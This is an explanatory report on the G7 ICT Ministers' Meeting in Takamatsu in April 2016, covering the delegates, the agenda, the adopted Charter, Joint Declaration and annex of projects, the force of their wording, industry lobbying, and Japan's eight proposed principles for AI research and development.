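# The G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, April 2016: agenda, participants and adopted documents

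## Why the meeting was called, who attended and what was on the agenda

On 29 and 30 April 2016, ministers and officials from the G7 countries and the European Union met in Takamatsu, in western Japan, to discuss information and communications technology (ICT). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) hosted the meeting, and its minister, Sanae Takaichi, chaired it. The delegates adopted a Charter, a Joint Declaration and an annex of national projects. They also discussed, but did not adopt, Japan's proposed principles for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development.

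### The G7 and its ministerial meetings

*G7 ICT Priorities* (Miller, 2016) calls the G7 an informal group. Its seven members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose leaders have met every year since 1975. The EU also takes part. Kagawa Prefecture's briefing for the host region, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の概要について*, notes that Russia participated as an eighth country until 2014, when the others suspended it over Ukraine. The presidency rotates among the members each year, and the country that holds it hosts the leaders' summit.

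Ministers also meet separately by subject, some regularly and others only once. *G7/8 Ministerial Institutions and Meetings, 1975-2002* (Kirton, 2003) traces the foreign and finance ministers' meetings back to 1975 but lists only one meeting of education ministers.

G7 ministers cannot make law. The texts they adopt are political commitments that no parliament ratifies and no court enforces, and a government that ignores them risks little beyond embarrassment. *G7 ICT Ministers Make Advances in Kagawa* (Dragus, 2016) calls the Takamatsu commitments "politically obligatory". Dragus wrote for the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that scores how far members keep their promises, and she put compliance with the leaders' priority ICT commitments of 1996 to 2014 at 84.5%. This high figure covers promises by presidents and prime ministers, so it is a weaker guide to compliance with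 commitments made by ministers.

### Why Japan called it

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016 and arranged ten ministerial meetings around the leaders' summit at Ise-Shima on 26 and 27 May. Kagawa Prefecture's calendar in *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合における取組み* lists Takamatsu third, after the foreign ministers' meeting in Hiroshima and the agriculture ministers' meeting in Niigata. It was the first ministerial meeting on ICT that Japan had hosted within the summit framework.

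Takaichi gave the official reason before the meeting, writing in *Greetings from Minister Sanae Takaichi* that the internet and smartphones had changed daily life since ICT ministers last met, and that the G7 should work out how to get the most growth and employment from what came next. MIC added a more political reason afterwards in its Japanese results sheet, *G7香川・高松情報通信大臣会合 開催結果* (2016). It said the internet supports democracy as well as the economy because information flows freely on it, and noted that a debate about security and privacy had recently developed around that freedom.

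Prestige was also a motive. In the ITU Association of Japan's *2016 New Year Greeting* (2016), the minister promised that the meeting would demonstrate Japan's leadership in ICT. Kagawa Prefecture's planning sheet, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の概要 （予定）*, listed two aims, to send the world a strong G7 message on ICT and to show Japan's latest technology to visiting ministers and the press. Twelve companies and organisations put on an exhibition next to the conference hall, which included a taxi with a translation system and radar for monitoring tsunamis. It drew 3,500 visits in three days.

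The Japan Times (2016) described the ministers' support for an open internet as apparently a response to state restrictions online in countries such as China and Russia. MIC's public account of its reasons mentions neither country, but its note on Takaichi's one-to-one talks, *バイ会談について*, gives this reading some support. Takaichi and the American delegate, Catherine Novelli, agreed to take the G7's results to the G20, which includes China and Russia, and to coordinate within the G7 so that the G20 discussion would not regress. China was to host the G20 summit that September.

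### The first in 20 years, or in 21

The delegates gave different figures for the length of the gap. In MIC's transcript of the *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi, Novelli and the Canadian delegate all counted 21 years, while the British and French delegates spoke of 20. Some of the difference is rounding, and the rest depends on whether a conference in South Africa counts.

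MIC counts the Brussels conference of 25 and 26 February 1995 as the previous meeting. Shigeki Suzuki, a vice-minister at MIC, told the Internet Governance Forum, a UN gathering on internet policy, that the previous meeting was in 1995, as Digital Watch reported in *Open forum* (2016). The Brussels conference was a G7 ministerial. According to the G7's *Chair's Conclusions* (1995), the leaders had asked for it at their Naples summit the year before, and the ministers agreed on eight principles for a "Global Information Society" and launched eleven pilot projects, from electronic libraries to telemedicine. The European Commission also planned to open it with a round table of 45 business leaders, as CORDIS, the EU's research news service, announced in *G7 Ministerial Conference on the Information Society*. Japan used a similar design in 2016, with principles, a list of projects open to partners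 and a business event alongside.

Dragus, by contrast, dated the last meeting to 1996. She did not say where it took place, but the G7 Research Group's *Global Information Society* page lists only one event for that year, the Information Society and Development Conference in Midrand, South Africa, on 13 to 15 May. Countries outside the G7 also took part. Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's deputy president, had asked for the conference while attending the one in Brussels, and the South African Communication Service, in *Launch of the ISAD Conference* (1996), presented it as the first to bring developed and developing countries together on the subject. Kirton also listed a 1996 information ministerial, but warned that non-members attended some of the meetings on the list.

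Dragus's description of 1996 raises another doubt. She wrote that the ministers agreed to implement the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, but CORDIS's *Conclusions of Information Society and Development Conference* lists thirteen key issues from Midrand, and the agreement is not among them.

The G7 convened the Takamatsu meeting for its own members, so "first in 21 years" is the sounder claim. If Midrand is counted, the gap is two weeks short of 20 years. The gap was only in ministers' meetings, as the leaders had adopted a charter on the information society at Okinawa in 2000.

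### The delegations

The table follows the attendance list in MIC's English press release, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016). For attendance, the PDF of that release is more reliable than the web page MIC published under the same title (2016), which puts the French delegate in the American row and the American delegate in the British row, and omits the British minister.

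| Member or observer | Delegate | Post | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Sanae Takaichi (chair) | Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications | Cabinet minister |
| Japan | Motoo Hayashi | Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry | Cabinet minister |
| Japan | Keiichi Koshimizu | Parliamentary Vice-Minister of Internal Affairs and Communications | Junior political post |
| EU | Andrus Ansip | Vice-President of the European Commission | Member of the Commission |
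| UK | Ed Vaizey | Minister of State for Culture and the Digital Economy | Minister below cabinet rank |
| Italy | Antonello Giacomelli | State Secretary for Economic Development | Minister below cabinet rank |
| Germany | Matthias Machnig | State Secretary, Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy | Senior official directly under the minister |
| US | Catherine Novelli | Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment, Department of State | Senior political appointee |
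| France | Pascal Faure | Director General for Enterprise at the economy ministry | Civil servant |
| Canada | Éric Dagenais | Assistant Deputy Minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Civil servant |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), observer | Houlin Zhao | Secretary-General | Head of the UN's telecoms agency |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), observer | Andrew Wyckoff | Director for Science, Technology and Innovation | Head of a directorate |

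In its Japanese results sheet MIC also counted a fourth Japanese politician, Shimpei Matsushita, its State Minister.

Of the seven countries, only the host sent a cabinet minister, and four sent people who were not ministers. The organisers had anticipated substitutes, since Kagawa's planning sheet allowed for ministers "including proxies". The mix of ranks arose partly because governments divide responsibility for ICT differently. The United States has no ICT ministry, and Vaizey answered to two Secretaries of State, one for business and one for culture, according to MIC's speakers' biographies. This explains less about France and Canada, which each sent a civil servant from a ministry that had a minister.

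Japan also sent a deputy, State Minister Noriko Horiuchi, when the G7's digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The delegates' ranks at Takamatsu did not affect the standing of the texts adopted there, because each delegate spoke for a government. But most of the people who agreed to the texts would have had to persuade someone above them before their governments spent money or changed laws.

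Kagawa Prefecture counted about 80 people at the table, some 60 of them from abroad. Another of its sheets, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の開催結果*, gives the same figure for foreign visitors but about 100 for the Japanese side, presumably because that count includes government staff who worked outside the room.

### The timetable and the four agenda items

Senior officials met on the morning and afternoon of 28 April, the day before the ministers, in the Kagawa International Conference Hall on Takamatsu's waterfront. The ministers met in the same building from 15:00 to 17:30 on 29 April, after a lunch and group photograph in Ritsurin Garden, and from 10:15 to 11:25 on 30 April. MIC gave these times in its results sheet and repeated them in a June report, *G7香川高松・情報通信大臣会合（伊勢志摩サミット・関係閣僚会合）報告* (2016). A press conference followed at 12:30 on 30 April, and the delegates visited an art museum on the island of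 Naoshima that afternoon.

The two sittings lasted three hours and 40 minutes in total. This gave the ministers an average of 55 minutes for each of the four agenda items, less whatever time they spent on reports from outside the room. That is too little time for eight delegations to negotiate a 34-paragraph declaration line by line. Kathy Brown, the head of the Internet Society, a non-profit body that works on internet standards and policy, mentioned months of preparation in CircleID's *Reflections on the G7 ICT Ministers Meeting in Japan* (2016). Most of the drafting must have happened then and in the officials' meetings. Brown also wrote of "two full days of discussions", which is accurate only if the side events are included.

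Japan had fixed the four items in advance, in nearly their final form.

The first agenda item was innovation and economic growth from new technologies. It dealt mainly with the Internet of Things (IoT), machines and everyday objects that exchange data over networks. The delegates agreed to link the bodies that promote IoT in each country. Japan made its proposal on AI under this item.

On the free flow of information and cybersecurity, the ministers discussed data localization, the legal requirement to keep data or servers inside a country. They agreed to oppose it except where it serves a legitimate public policy objective. They also discussed criminal and terrorist uses of ICT and common measures of cyber risk.

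The item on global challenges covered access to the internet, ageing societies and disasters. The figure that delegates repeated most often to the press, 1.5 billion more people online by 2020, came from this item. Japan also suggested that the G7 work together on "quality" infrastructure. According to MIC's Japanese sheet, the other members were broadly in favour, but the ministry's English release records only the proposal.

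International cooperation came last, and under it the delegates adopted the texts.

Takaichi held three bilateral meetings as well. She also discussed broadband in developing countries with Novelli and the IoT with Vaizey. The British and Japanese governments agreed to speed up official-level work on bringing their private IoT groups together, and the British side suggested starting with standards, security and smart cities. Ansip and Takaichi welcomed new joint work on robots. Germany does not appear in MIC's note, but Machnig told the press conference that Germany and Japan had signed a memorandum on Industry 4.0, the German name for networked manufacturing.

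### The students and the industry panels

Two other gatherings reported to the ministers. One was the Students' Summit on 12 December 2015, where ten students from the G7 countries and Sweden (for the EU) met for just over two hours in the same hall, before about 100 observers. Kagawa Prefecture, Takamatsu City and a local promotion council organised it with MIC's support. In MIC's report, *G7 ICT Students' Summit in Takamatsu, Kagawa*, the students seem warier than the ministers. They worried about dependence on smartphones and about propaganda. They also thought that robots might one day surpass humans, though they expected this to lead to better products and a better use of people's labour. Their closing statement, built from ten keywords they chose, called for an "innovative, accessible and non-addictive technological world".

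The Multi-Stakeholders' Conference was the larger event, with 300 people attending in person and a live broadcast. It was named after the multi-stakeholder approach, in which governments make internet policy together with companies, civil society and technical bodies. MIC ran it on 29 April from 9:00 to 14:50, ending ten minutes before the ministers' meeting began. Vaizey, Ansip, Zhao and Jun Murai of Keio University, a pioneer of the Japanese internet, gave keynote speeches, and Novelli also spoke. Three 50-minute panels closely followed the ministers' agenda. MIC's summary, *G7 ICT Multi-stakeholders' Conference in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), lists the speakers and conclusions.

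- **Innovation and growth.** Murai moderated, with Molly Gavin of Qualcomm, Marc Vancoppenolle of Nokia and Roswell Wolff of Sigfox. They wanted governments to refrain from data localization and to harmonise radio spectrum across borders.
- **Internet governance and cybersecurity.** Hiroaki Nakanishi, the chairman of Hitachi, moderated, with Hiromichi Shinohara of NTT, Brown of the Internet Society and Mark Hughes of BT Security. They backed the multi-stakeholder approach and asked for more sharing of good practice in protecting critical systems.
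- **Global challenges.** Hiroshi Komiyama of the Mitsubishi Research Institute moderated, with Joel Kaplan of Facebook, Michael Rotert of the internet industry association ECO, Jeroen Tas of Philips and Neil Crockett of Digital Catapult. They talked mostly about health, and advised governments to regulate with care.

Seven of the ten panellists worked for companies and an eighth led a trade association. Brown came from a non-profit and a professor chaired one session, but nobody spoke for consumers, trade unions or human rights groups. On its page for the *G7 ICT Multi-Stakeholders' Conference*, MIC named the business federations Keidanren and BUSINESSEUROPE and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as co-hosts. This was a narrow selection by the usual meaning of "multi-stakeholder", and it made the conference more like an industry forum.

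The moderators presented their conclusions at the ministers' 70-minute second session on 30 April, and the ministers welcomed the outcome in paragraph 5 of the Joint Declaration (G7, 2016), issued the same day. Takaichi called the outcome valuable input. It can hardly have changed the declaration's wording much, because the officials' meetings were already over and the ministers were due to adopt the text that morning. Where the panels and the ministers agree, as on data localization, the ministers more likely drew on the written comments that industry and internet bodies had sent in beforehand.

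## What the Charter, the Joint Declaration and the annex commit the G7 to

The *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* sets out what the G7 members want from ICT, the principles they share and the strategies they support. The Joint Declaration turns those strategies into actions, and the annex lists national projects that other members can join. According to MIC's transcript of the closing press conference, Takaichi described the Charter as a guide to the next 10 to 15 years, though the Charter itself has no end date.

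The declaration closely follows the Charter's strategies. Both texts have five headings in the same order, and their 13 sub-headings match almost word for word.

### Goals, principles and actions

The Charter has 19 paragraphs and starts with three goals: a better quality of life, economic growth through innovation, and sustainable and inclusive development. The members defined these goals broadly enough to include democracy, food security and climate change.

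Four principles follow. People have the same human rights online as offline, and governments should judge digital progress by those rights as well as by economic growth. Information should flow freely, subject to rules on privacy and data protection. Governments should keep to the multi-stakeholder approach in internet policy. Networks should reach more people and more objects, under laws predictable enough to attract investment.

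Dragus noticed that only the Charter mentions democracy and human rights. None of the five strategies deals with human rights as such, and the declaration follows the strategies. The ministers therefore adopted a principle on human rights but no action under that name. Their paragraph on privacy comes closest to one.

The declaration's actions begin with access. The ministers encourage private investment in networks, plan to share advice on keeping prices down, and promote digital skills, especially for groups such as women and girls, older people and people with disabilities. On the free flow of information, they oppose some data localization, work towards privacy rules that are effective across borders, and support cybersecurity based on managing risk. The innovation section covers open markets, technical standards, open government data, skills, intellectual property and research on emerging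 technologies such as AI.

In the part on global challenges, the ministers promise to share their experience of using ICT for the 2030 Agenda, the development goals the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015. The last part, on cooperation, refers readers to the annex.

### The national projects

The annex contains 35 entries, plus an invitation from Japan to a mid-term review seminar. Japan sponsored 11 of the entries, Canada seven, the EU six, Italy five, Britain and France four each, and the United States and Germany three each. Only five entries, including the one on networked AI, have more than one sponsor. The annex therefore mostly lists what each government was already doing or wanted to promote.

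Some entries are concrete. Britain offered partners a place in the 5G research centre at the University of Surrey, which had a test network on its campus. Japan offered to share real-time analysis from NICTER, a system that observes malicious activity on the internet. Others hardly describe a project. One reads, in full, "Japan welcomes collaboration to address global issues such as disaster risk reduction."

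Members committed to very little by adopting this list. In the opening sentence of the published text, they "seek to share information" on the projects and encourage one another "to consider expanding collaboration", which does not oblige any of them to expand it. The only sum in the annex, more than $20 billion, is the value of investment in over 65 initiatives that participants announced at a US and World Bank event two weeks earlier. Some were already running, and the G7 as a group pledged none of the money.

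### Reading a clause by its verb

No court enforces these texts, so their force depends mostly on the choice of verb. The G7 Research Group's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (Kirton, Kokotsis and colleagues, 2016), in the edition updated two days after the meeting, sorts verbs into those that make a commitment, those that sometimes do and those that do not.

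| Wording | Example | What it amounts to | Do Kirton and colleagues count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We commit to" | Sharing experience of ICT for the 2030 Agenda (paragraph 28) | A firm promise, in this case of something easy | Yes |
| "We oppose" | Forced access to source code (paragraph 26) | A position that others can quote back at a government | Not on the list, but "shall ourselves object" counts |
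| "We seek to" | Promoting the annex projects in other forums (paragraph 32) | A promise to try | Yes |
| "We encourage" | Private investment in networks (paragraph 11) | Approval of what somebody else does | Sometimes |
| "We recognize the importance of" | Research and education networks (paragraph 12) | An opinion | No |
| "Japan welcomes" | The CyberGreen project on measuring cyber risk (annex) | An invitation from one member | No |

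The ministers wrote "we commit" in five paragraphs of the declaration, but in none of them did they promise money, a new law or a result by a given date. In paragraph 7 they commit to "take the following actions", but they introduce the actions on access, information and innovation with "we encourage the following actions". In paragraph 33 they commit to following up the declaration "at the Presidency's discretion", so the next chair can choose not to follow it up.

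The commitments also differ in who has to act. Paragraph 11 depends on private investors, while an annex entry is an offer by the member it names. Beneficiaries tended to interpret such offers as stronger commitments than they were. CyberGreen (2016) reported that Japan had announced its intent to collaborate with the project. In the annex, Japan only welcomed collaboration on it and did not say what Japan would contribute.

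On this reading, the two sentences that begin "We oppose" are among the strongest in the declaration, despite their qualifications. A G7 government that later adopted a rule of the kind described there would contradict the declaration it had agreed to.

### The count of 35 commitments

Dragus counted 35 commitments in the declaration. Under the Toronto group's rules, a commitment must be distinct from the others, specific enough to measure, politically binding, about future action, and binding on the members themselves. One sentence can contain several commitments. For example, Kirton and colleagues count a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and alternative energy as two because it includes two measures.

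Dragus did not list her 35. The annex happens to have 35 entries too, but she attributed her figure to the declaration, and "welcome" does not count as a commitment under the group's rules. Her other figure, 16 pages, covers all three texts: six pages for the declaration, four for the Charter and six for the annex. (MIC's copy of the Charter runs onto a fifth page.)

The foreign ministers made 40 commitments that spring and the agriculture ministers 43, so the number made at Takamatsu was fairly typical. The count is a poor guide to ambition because it gives a promise to share experience the same weight as a promise to spend a billion dollars. Kirton and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had mostly treated every commitment as equally important.

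The total also depends on coding rules, which change. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) moves "should" from the verbs that indicate a commitment to those that sometimes do, although coders may still treat it as a commitment in most cases. This would affect any count that included the Charter, where the members wrote that they "should" promote access, strengthen collaboration and work with other countries.

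The 84.5% compliance figure covers leaders' earlier ICT promises, not the commitments in the Takamatsu documents. The group lacks the capacity to check every promise, so it scores only priority ones, over the following year. Dragus published her article the day after the Takamatsu meeting, when there was no compliance to measure, and cited the figure as a standard for the leaders to match at Ise-Shima.

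She did predict that the ministers would probably carry out their own commitments. Her reasons included the texts' plans for monitoring and for another meeting in 2017. She also cited the creation of a working group, which does not appear in any of them.

### Data localization

In paragraph 17 the ministers oppose data localization requirements only where they are "unjustifiable taking into account legitimate public policy objectives". They do not list the legitimate objectives, set a test for what is justifiable or name anyone to decide. Each government can therefore judge its own rules, and one that localizes data in the name of security or privacy can say it complies. Under the clause, that government still has to give a reason, and the others can cite the agreed text if the reason is bad.

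MIC put it more strongly in its English summary, writing that the ministers agreed to oppose localization that is likely to hinder the free flow of information, "except for cases with legitimate public policy objectives". Under that wording, a government that wants to localize data has to show that it qualifies for the exception, whereas under the adopted text an objector has to show that the requirement is unjustifiable.

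MIC's version is weaker in one respect, though. Suppose a country makes every online shop store its sales records locally so that tax inspectors can read them. MIC's wording exempts the law because collecting tax is a legitimate objective. Under paragraph 17, another government could still object that the requirement is unjustifiable because inspectors can read records stored abroad just as well.

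MIC's summary also words the G7's position on crime more strongly than the Charter does. According to the summary, the members agreed to "strongly oppose" criminal and terrorist uses of ICT, while in the Charter they recognise the challenges such uses pose and commit to addressing them. In both cases the adopted wording is the better one to cite, because the summary is a "tentative translation" of one member's account.

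### Source code

Source code is the human-readable form of a program, and anyone who has it can study how the program works or copy it. Companies want to keep it secret, but governments sometimes want to inspect it for security flaws or backdoors before they allow a product into the country.

In paragraph 26 the ministers mainly side with the companies, with four limits. They oppose "generally applicable" policies, so the clause does not cover a demand made of one supplier in a particular case. They mention only "mass market software", which they do not define but which would ordinarily mean products sold in the same form to many customers, rather than a system built for one power company or one army. The demand must also be a condition of market access, so the clause does not cover a court order to produce code as evidence. Finally, the ministers recognise governments' "legitimate interest"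 in assessing the security of these products.

That last limit is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. A government could require source code from every seller of mass market software and call it a security assessment. The ministers did not say whether an assessment may include reading the code, a point that a company and a regulator would dispute.

G7 leaders repeated the sentence in their May 2016 cyber principles, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of policy texts. According to the G7 Research Group, the ICT ministers kept both this sentence and the clause on data localization almost unchanged in 2017.

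### The 1.5 billion new users

The declaration's only numerical target is to bring 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. Ansip told reporters that a little over 3 billion people had internet access, so the target implied growth of about half in less than five years. In paragraph 9, the G7 wrote that "we seek to catalyze multi-stakeholder efforts" to achieve it. The ministers were thus committing to try to prompt efforts by companies, development banks and others as well as governments, not promising the growth itself. The paragraph gives no starting figure, no share for each member and no budget.

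The number is the same as that of the Global Connect Initiative, the first entry in the annex. The initiative is a US programme to persuade governments and development banks to treat internet access as basic infrastructure.

People stated the promise more firmly when they repeated it. MIC dropped the word "catalyze" in its summary and wrote that the ministers had agreed to "seek to bring" the new users online. In the MIC transcript, Takaichi said that the G7 had decided to aim for the figure, Ansip called it "a really ambitious aim", and Vaizey listed it among the goals of the Charter, although the Charter does not include it. The Japan Times reported that the ministers had agreed to work more closely to connect another 1.5 billion people.

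Because of this difference, the number of internet users in 2020 does not show whether the ministers kept their promise. Internet use was already growing, so the world could have reached the figure without the G7's help, or missed it even though every member tried hard.

### What industry and the Internet Society had asked for

Three trade associations lobbied for the declaration's language on markets and data: the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in the United States, DIGITALEUROPE, and the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA). *ICT Industry Recommendations for G7 and ICT Ministerial* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2016), published on 17 February, contains their six requests. They also met senior G7 officials two days before the ministers' meeting, as they announced in *Tech Groups See Promise for Innovation Policy in Upcoming G7 Summit* (ITI, DIGITALEUROPE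 and JEITA, 2016).

| Subject | What the associations wanted | What the ministers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Data localization | No requirements to store or process data locally, or to use local facilities, hardware or services | Opposition to "unjustifiable" requirements only |
| Cybersecurity | Risk management, and no prescribed standards for individual technologies | Support for risk management, with nothing on prescribed standards |
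| Privacy | Policies that draw on existing frameworks and promote commerce | "High standards" of protection across jurisdictions |
| Standards and technology transfer | Industry-led standards, and no forced disclosure of any proprietary information | Standards led "primarily" by industry, and opposition to forced disclosure of mass market source code |
| Transparency | Advance notice of draft rules and a chance to comment | "Meaningful consultation" on technology rules, with no mention of advance notice |
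| Open markets | Non-discriminatory access for ICT goods and services | Encouragement of open markets and non-discriminatory treatment of companies |

ITI (2016) was delighted, and wrote on 3 May that the governments had reflected its recommendations "often word for word". This is true of some phrases. The associations had asked for consultation "to encourage innovative, flexible, and cost-effective solutions", and paragraph 22 ends with the same seven words. The match is too long to be a coincidence, although both sides may have taken the words from an earlier document. But the associations wanted consultation with the private sector, and the ministers added foreign governments and "all impacted stakeholders".

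The governments kept more freedom than the associations wanted on the two points where companies had most to gain. ITI did not acknowledge this. It praised the G7 for "opposing data localization requirements", leaving out the word "unjustifiable".

The associations' requests the next year suggest they had noticed the limits. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Global Industry Association Recommended Outcomes for G7 2017* (2017), they accepted public policy exceptions on localization if these were "limited and narrowly-tailored". They also asked the G7 to oppose forced transfer of algorithms and encryption keys as well as source code.

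MIC's consultation questionnaire included a question on how to deal with countries that "reject supporting or intentionally ignore" the multi-stakeholder approach. In its reply of 24 February, the Internet Society (2016) urged the G7 to reaffirm that approach, recognise national research and education networks, and support "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a product from the start. The ministers did all three, though they promised to give stakeholders priority in domestic policymaking only "where appropriate".

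Writing on CircleID, Kathy Brown, the society's president, welcomed the result. She noted that the ministers had taken up the recommendation on privacy by design. She considered the annex very important and read it as an invitation to all stakeholders to work on concrete issues. The society had also warned the G7 about government mass surveillance and attempts to restrict encryption. The ministers mentioned neither in the texts they adopted, and Brown did not comment on the omission.

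## Where artificial intelligence stood in the talks and in the adopted texts

Japan proposed eight principles for AI research and development at Takamatsu. The other delegations were willing to discuss them, but the G7 included none of them in the Charter, the Joint Declaration or the annex.

### The expert conference

The proposal grew out of work that MIC began in 2015. That June, a study group under Jun Murai, who later gave a keynote speech at the Multi-Stakeholders' Conference, recommended principles for research on "intelligent ICT", which includes AI. MIC then set up a larger expert conference on networked AI. It first met on 2 February 2016, according to slides MIC prepared that April. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired it, with Murai as adviser, and its members included engineers, lawyers, economists and philosophers.

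The experts published their interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), on 15 April, two weeks before the ministers met. They expected networked AI to develop in four stages. AI systems would first work separately to help people, then coordinate with one another, then extend people's physical and mental abilities, and finally become a constant presence in daily life. The report also covered AI that worked offline, because most of it could be connected to a network and the experts expected much of it to be, so in practice "networked AI" meant nearly all AI.

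The experts listed ten kinds of risk, from hacking and accidents to the manipulation of voters. They thought opaque algorithms could cause trouble in the first stage, but placed the loss of human control in the fourth. In its summary of the report, MIC wrote that such a loss could result from superintelligence or from the "singularity", the point at which AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating pace. The experts treated loss of control as an uncertain risk, meaning that nobody could estimate its probability or scale, and advised the government to prepare for several scenarios.

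They wrote in their introduction, however, that people still designed the systems and made the rules, and could therefore decide what kind of society AI would help to create. They also recorded the opinion that any principles should balance the accelerator, the steering wheel and the brake.

The experts modeled their proposal on the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security, which governments and companies consult although they are not legally binding. They also cited Fumio Shimpo, a law professor and member of the conference, who had already adapted the OECD's eight privacy principles into eight principles for robots. The experts wanted a framework that people would refer to internationally, and they ended the report with the hope that the G7 and the OECD would debate the subject further.

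### What the newspapers expected

On the day the report came out, The Japan Times said that Takaichi would present eight principles and call for deeper discussion. It also said the ministers would probably discuss copyright in music and novels made by AI, a subject that did not come up in MIC's press release or at the closing press conference.

The next day, the Thai newspaper The Nation went further in *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), describing a Japanese plan for "international rules with which AI developers will have to comply". The rules would require that people be able to stop an AI program in an emergency and correct its "wrong trains of thought".

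MIC's one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, does not support this. It describes the future guideline as a "framework taken into account" in research and development, so a developer could consider it and still decide against following it. MIC asked the G7 only to "begin discussions and considerations" towards such a framework, not to approve one.

In the interim report, the experts gave the emergency stop as an example of a control method to study, but The Nation presented it as a likely requirement. Further down, the same article called the principles "guidelines" and said Japan expected the ministers to support continued discussion, which was close to what happened.

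Both newspapers also repeated an estimate that AI would be worth 121 trillion yen to Japan by 2045. This is how much more Japanese industries would sell in that one year than in a baseline forecast, though The Japan Times called it an "economic return". The corresponding gain in GDP, which leaves out what firms buy from one another, was 68 trillion yen. The Mitsubishi Research Institute derived both figures from interviews with at least five experts per sector, whose answers implied anything from 44 to 188 trillion yen in extra sales. The estimate also includes the effects of robots, big data and the IoT.

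### The eight principles

The handout explains each principle in one line. The interim report is much more detailed, though the experts proposed many of its items only as subjects for study. The table's second column closely follows the handout's wording.

| Principle | Explanation in the handout | Examples from the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Ensuring the ability to explain and verify the AI network system's behaviour | Avoiding "black box" algorithms; keeping records of operation |
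| 2. User assistance | Giving consideration so that the system can assist users and give them appropriate opportunities to choose | Well-chosen default settings; designs that disabled people can use |
| 3. Controllability | Ensuring that humans can control the system | Emergency stops; limits on network access |
| 4. Security | Ensuring the system's robustness and dependability | Resistance to cyber attacks, interference with sensors and physical attacks |
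| 5. Safety | Giving consideration so that the system will not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Keeping inherent hazards to the necessary minimum |
| 6. Privacy | Giving consideration so that the system will not infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Protection of the home, personal data and information from the brain |
| 7. Ethics | Respecting human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development | Building ethical rules into AI; care in linking brains to machines |
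| 8. Accountability | Researchers and developers being accountable to users and other stakeholders | Providing information and talking to those affected |

Transparency had two parts, explanation and verification. If a bank's AI system refused someone a loan, for example, the bank would have to explain which facts counted against the applicant, and an inspector would need a way to verify that the system had actually reached its decision that way. The experts wanted AI systems to be able to produce explanations of their decisions, as far as their design allowed, but did not say how much explanation would be enough. They also proposed research on recording what a system does and on turning what it has learned into symbols that people can read.

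On controllability, the experts first considered how a system might go wrong. AI systems might interact unexpectedly on a network, a user or an outsider might alter a system, or a system might alter itself. The experts suggested two kinds of control, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for both. One limits what a system can do, for example by restricting its abilities or its access to the outside world. The other shapes what it tries to do, through its rules, its goals and its reward function, the score that a learning system tries to maximise. They also asked who should have the right to control a system.

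The handout given to the ministers included almost none of this. It covered controllability in one short line, and a minister who read only the handout could not tell whether Japan meant an off switch or limits on the kinds of AI that anyone should build.

The handout also uses a stronger verb for human control than for safety. Developers would "ensure" that people can control a system but only "give consideration" to keeping it from endangering lives. The Japanese text makes the same distinction, so it did not come from the translation. Perhaps MIC thought that no developer could guarantee that accidents would never happen.

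### Takaichi's presentation

Takaichi made her proposal on 29 April, under the agenda item on innovation. MIC's staff later summarised it in slides for the conference that succeeded the expert group. She asked the G7 countries to lead an international discussion on the effects of networked AI and on drawing up development principles, with help from the OECD and others. Governments, companies, researchers and the public would all take part. The staff called the eight principles a *tatakidai*, a rough draft meant for others to criticise.

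The delegates had little time to criticise the eight principles, let alone examine each one, because the same short agenda item also covered the IoT. MIC's published accounts do not record a debate on any of the principles.

After the session Takaichi told reporters that she had been "generally supported" in calling for further discussion, as The Japan Times reported that day.

### AI in the three adopted texts

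The Charter does not mention AI. In its section on innovation, the G7 promised to do more to "facilitate R&D and adoption of emerging technologies", a broad term that includes AI.

AI appears once in the Joint Declaration, in paragraph 27. There the G7 ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on emerging technologies, and listed the IoT, big data analytics, 5G, AI and robotics, in that order. They also planned to ensure that their policies would take account of the "broader societal and economic implications" of these technologies while "remaining technology neutral".

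A technology-neutral policy does not favour or single out a particular technology. A privacy law, for example, is neutral if it applies equally to a paper file, a database and an AI system. Japan's proposed guideline for AI research fits awkwardly with this principle because it singles out AI. A voluntary guideline would be compatible with neutrality, but nothing in paragraph 27 supports the idea that AI needs its own principles. The ministers' first promise there is to encourage research, and they named no particular risk.

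In paragraph 32, the ministers welcomed "initiatives to assess the social and economic impact of ICTs". The paragraph does not mention AI, but such initiatives would include the study of AI's effects that Japan wanted.

Japan's proposal appears most clearly in the annex, in one entry under "Fostering Innovation". There, Japan, Germany and Italy "welcome collaboration" on a study of services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. As part of the study, the three governments planned to exchange views on "possible principles in development of networked AI" and on its social and economic effects.

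This wording is more cautious than the handout's. MIC had called it "necessary" to begin work towards an international guideline, whereas the annex entry offers only "possible principles" to discuss. The sponsors did not name any of the eight principles or set a date for a result. Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the EU did not sponsor the entry, but they mildly endorsed the study by agreeing to the annex as a whole.

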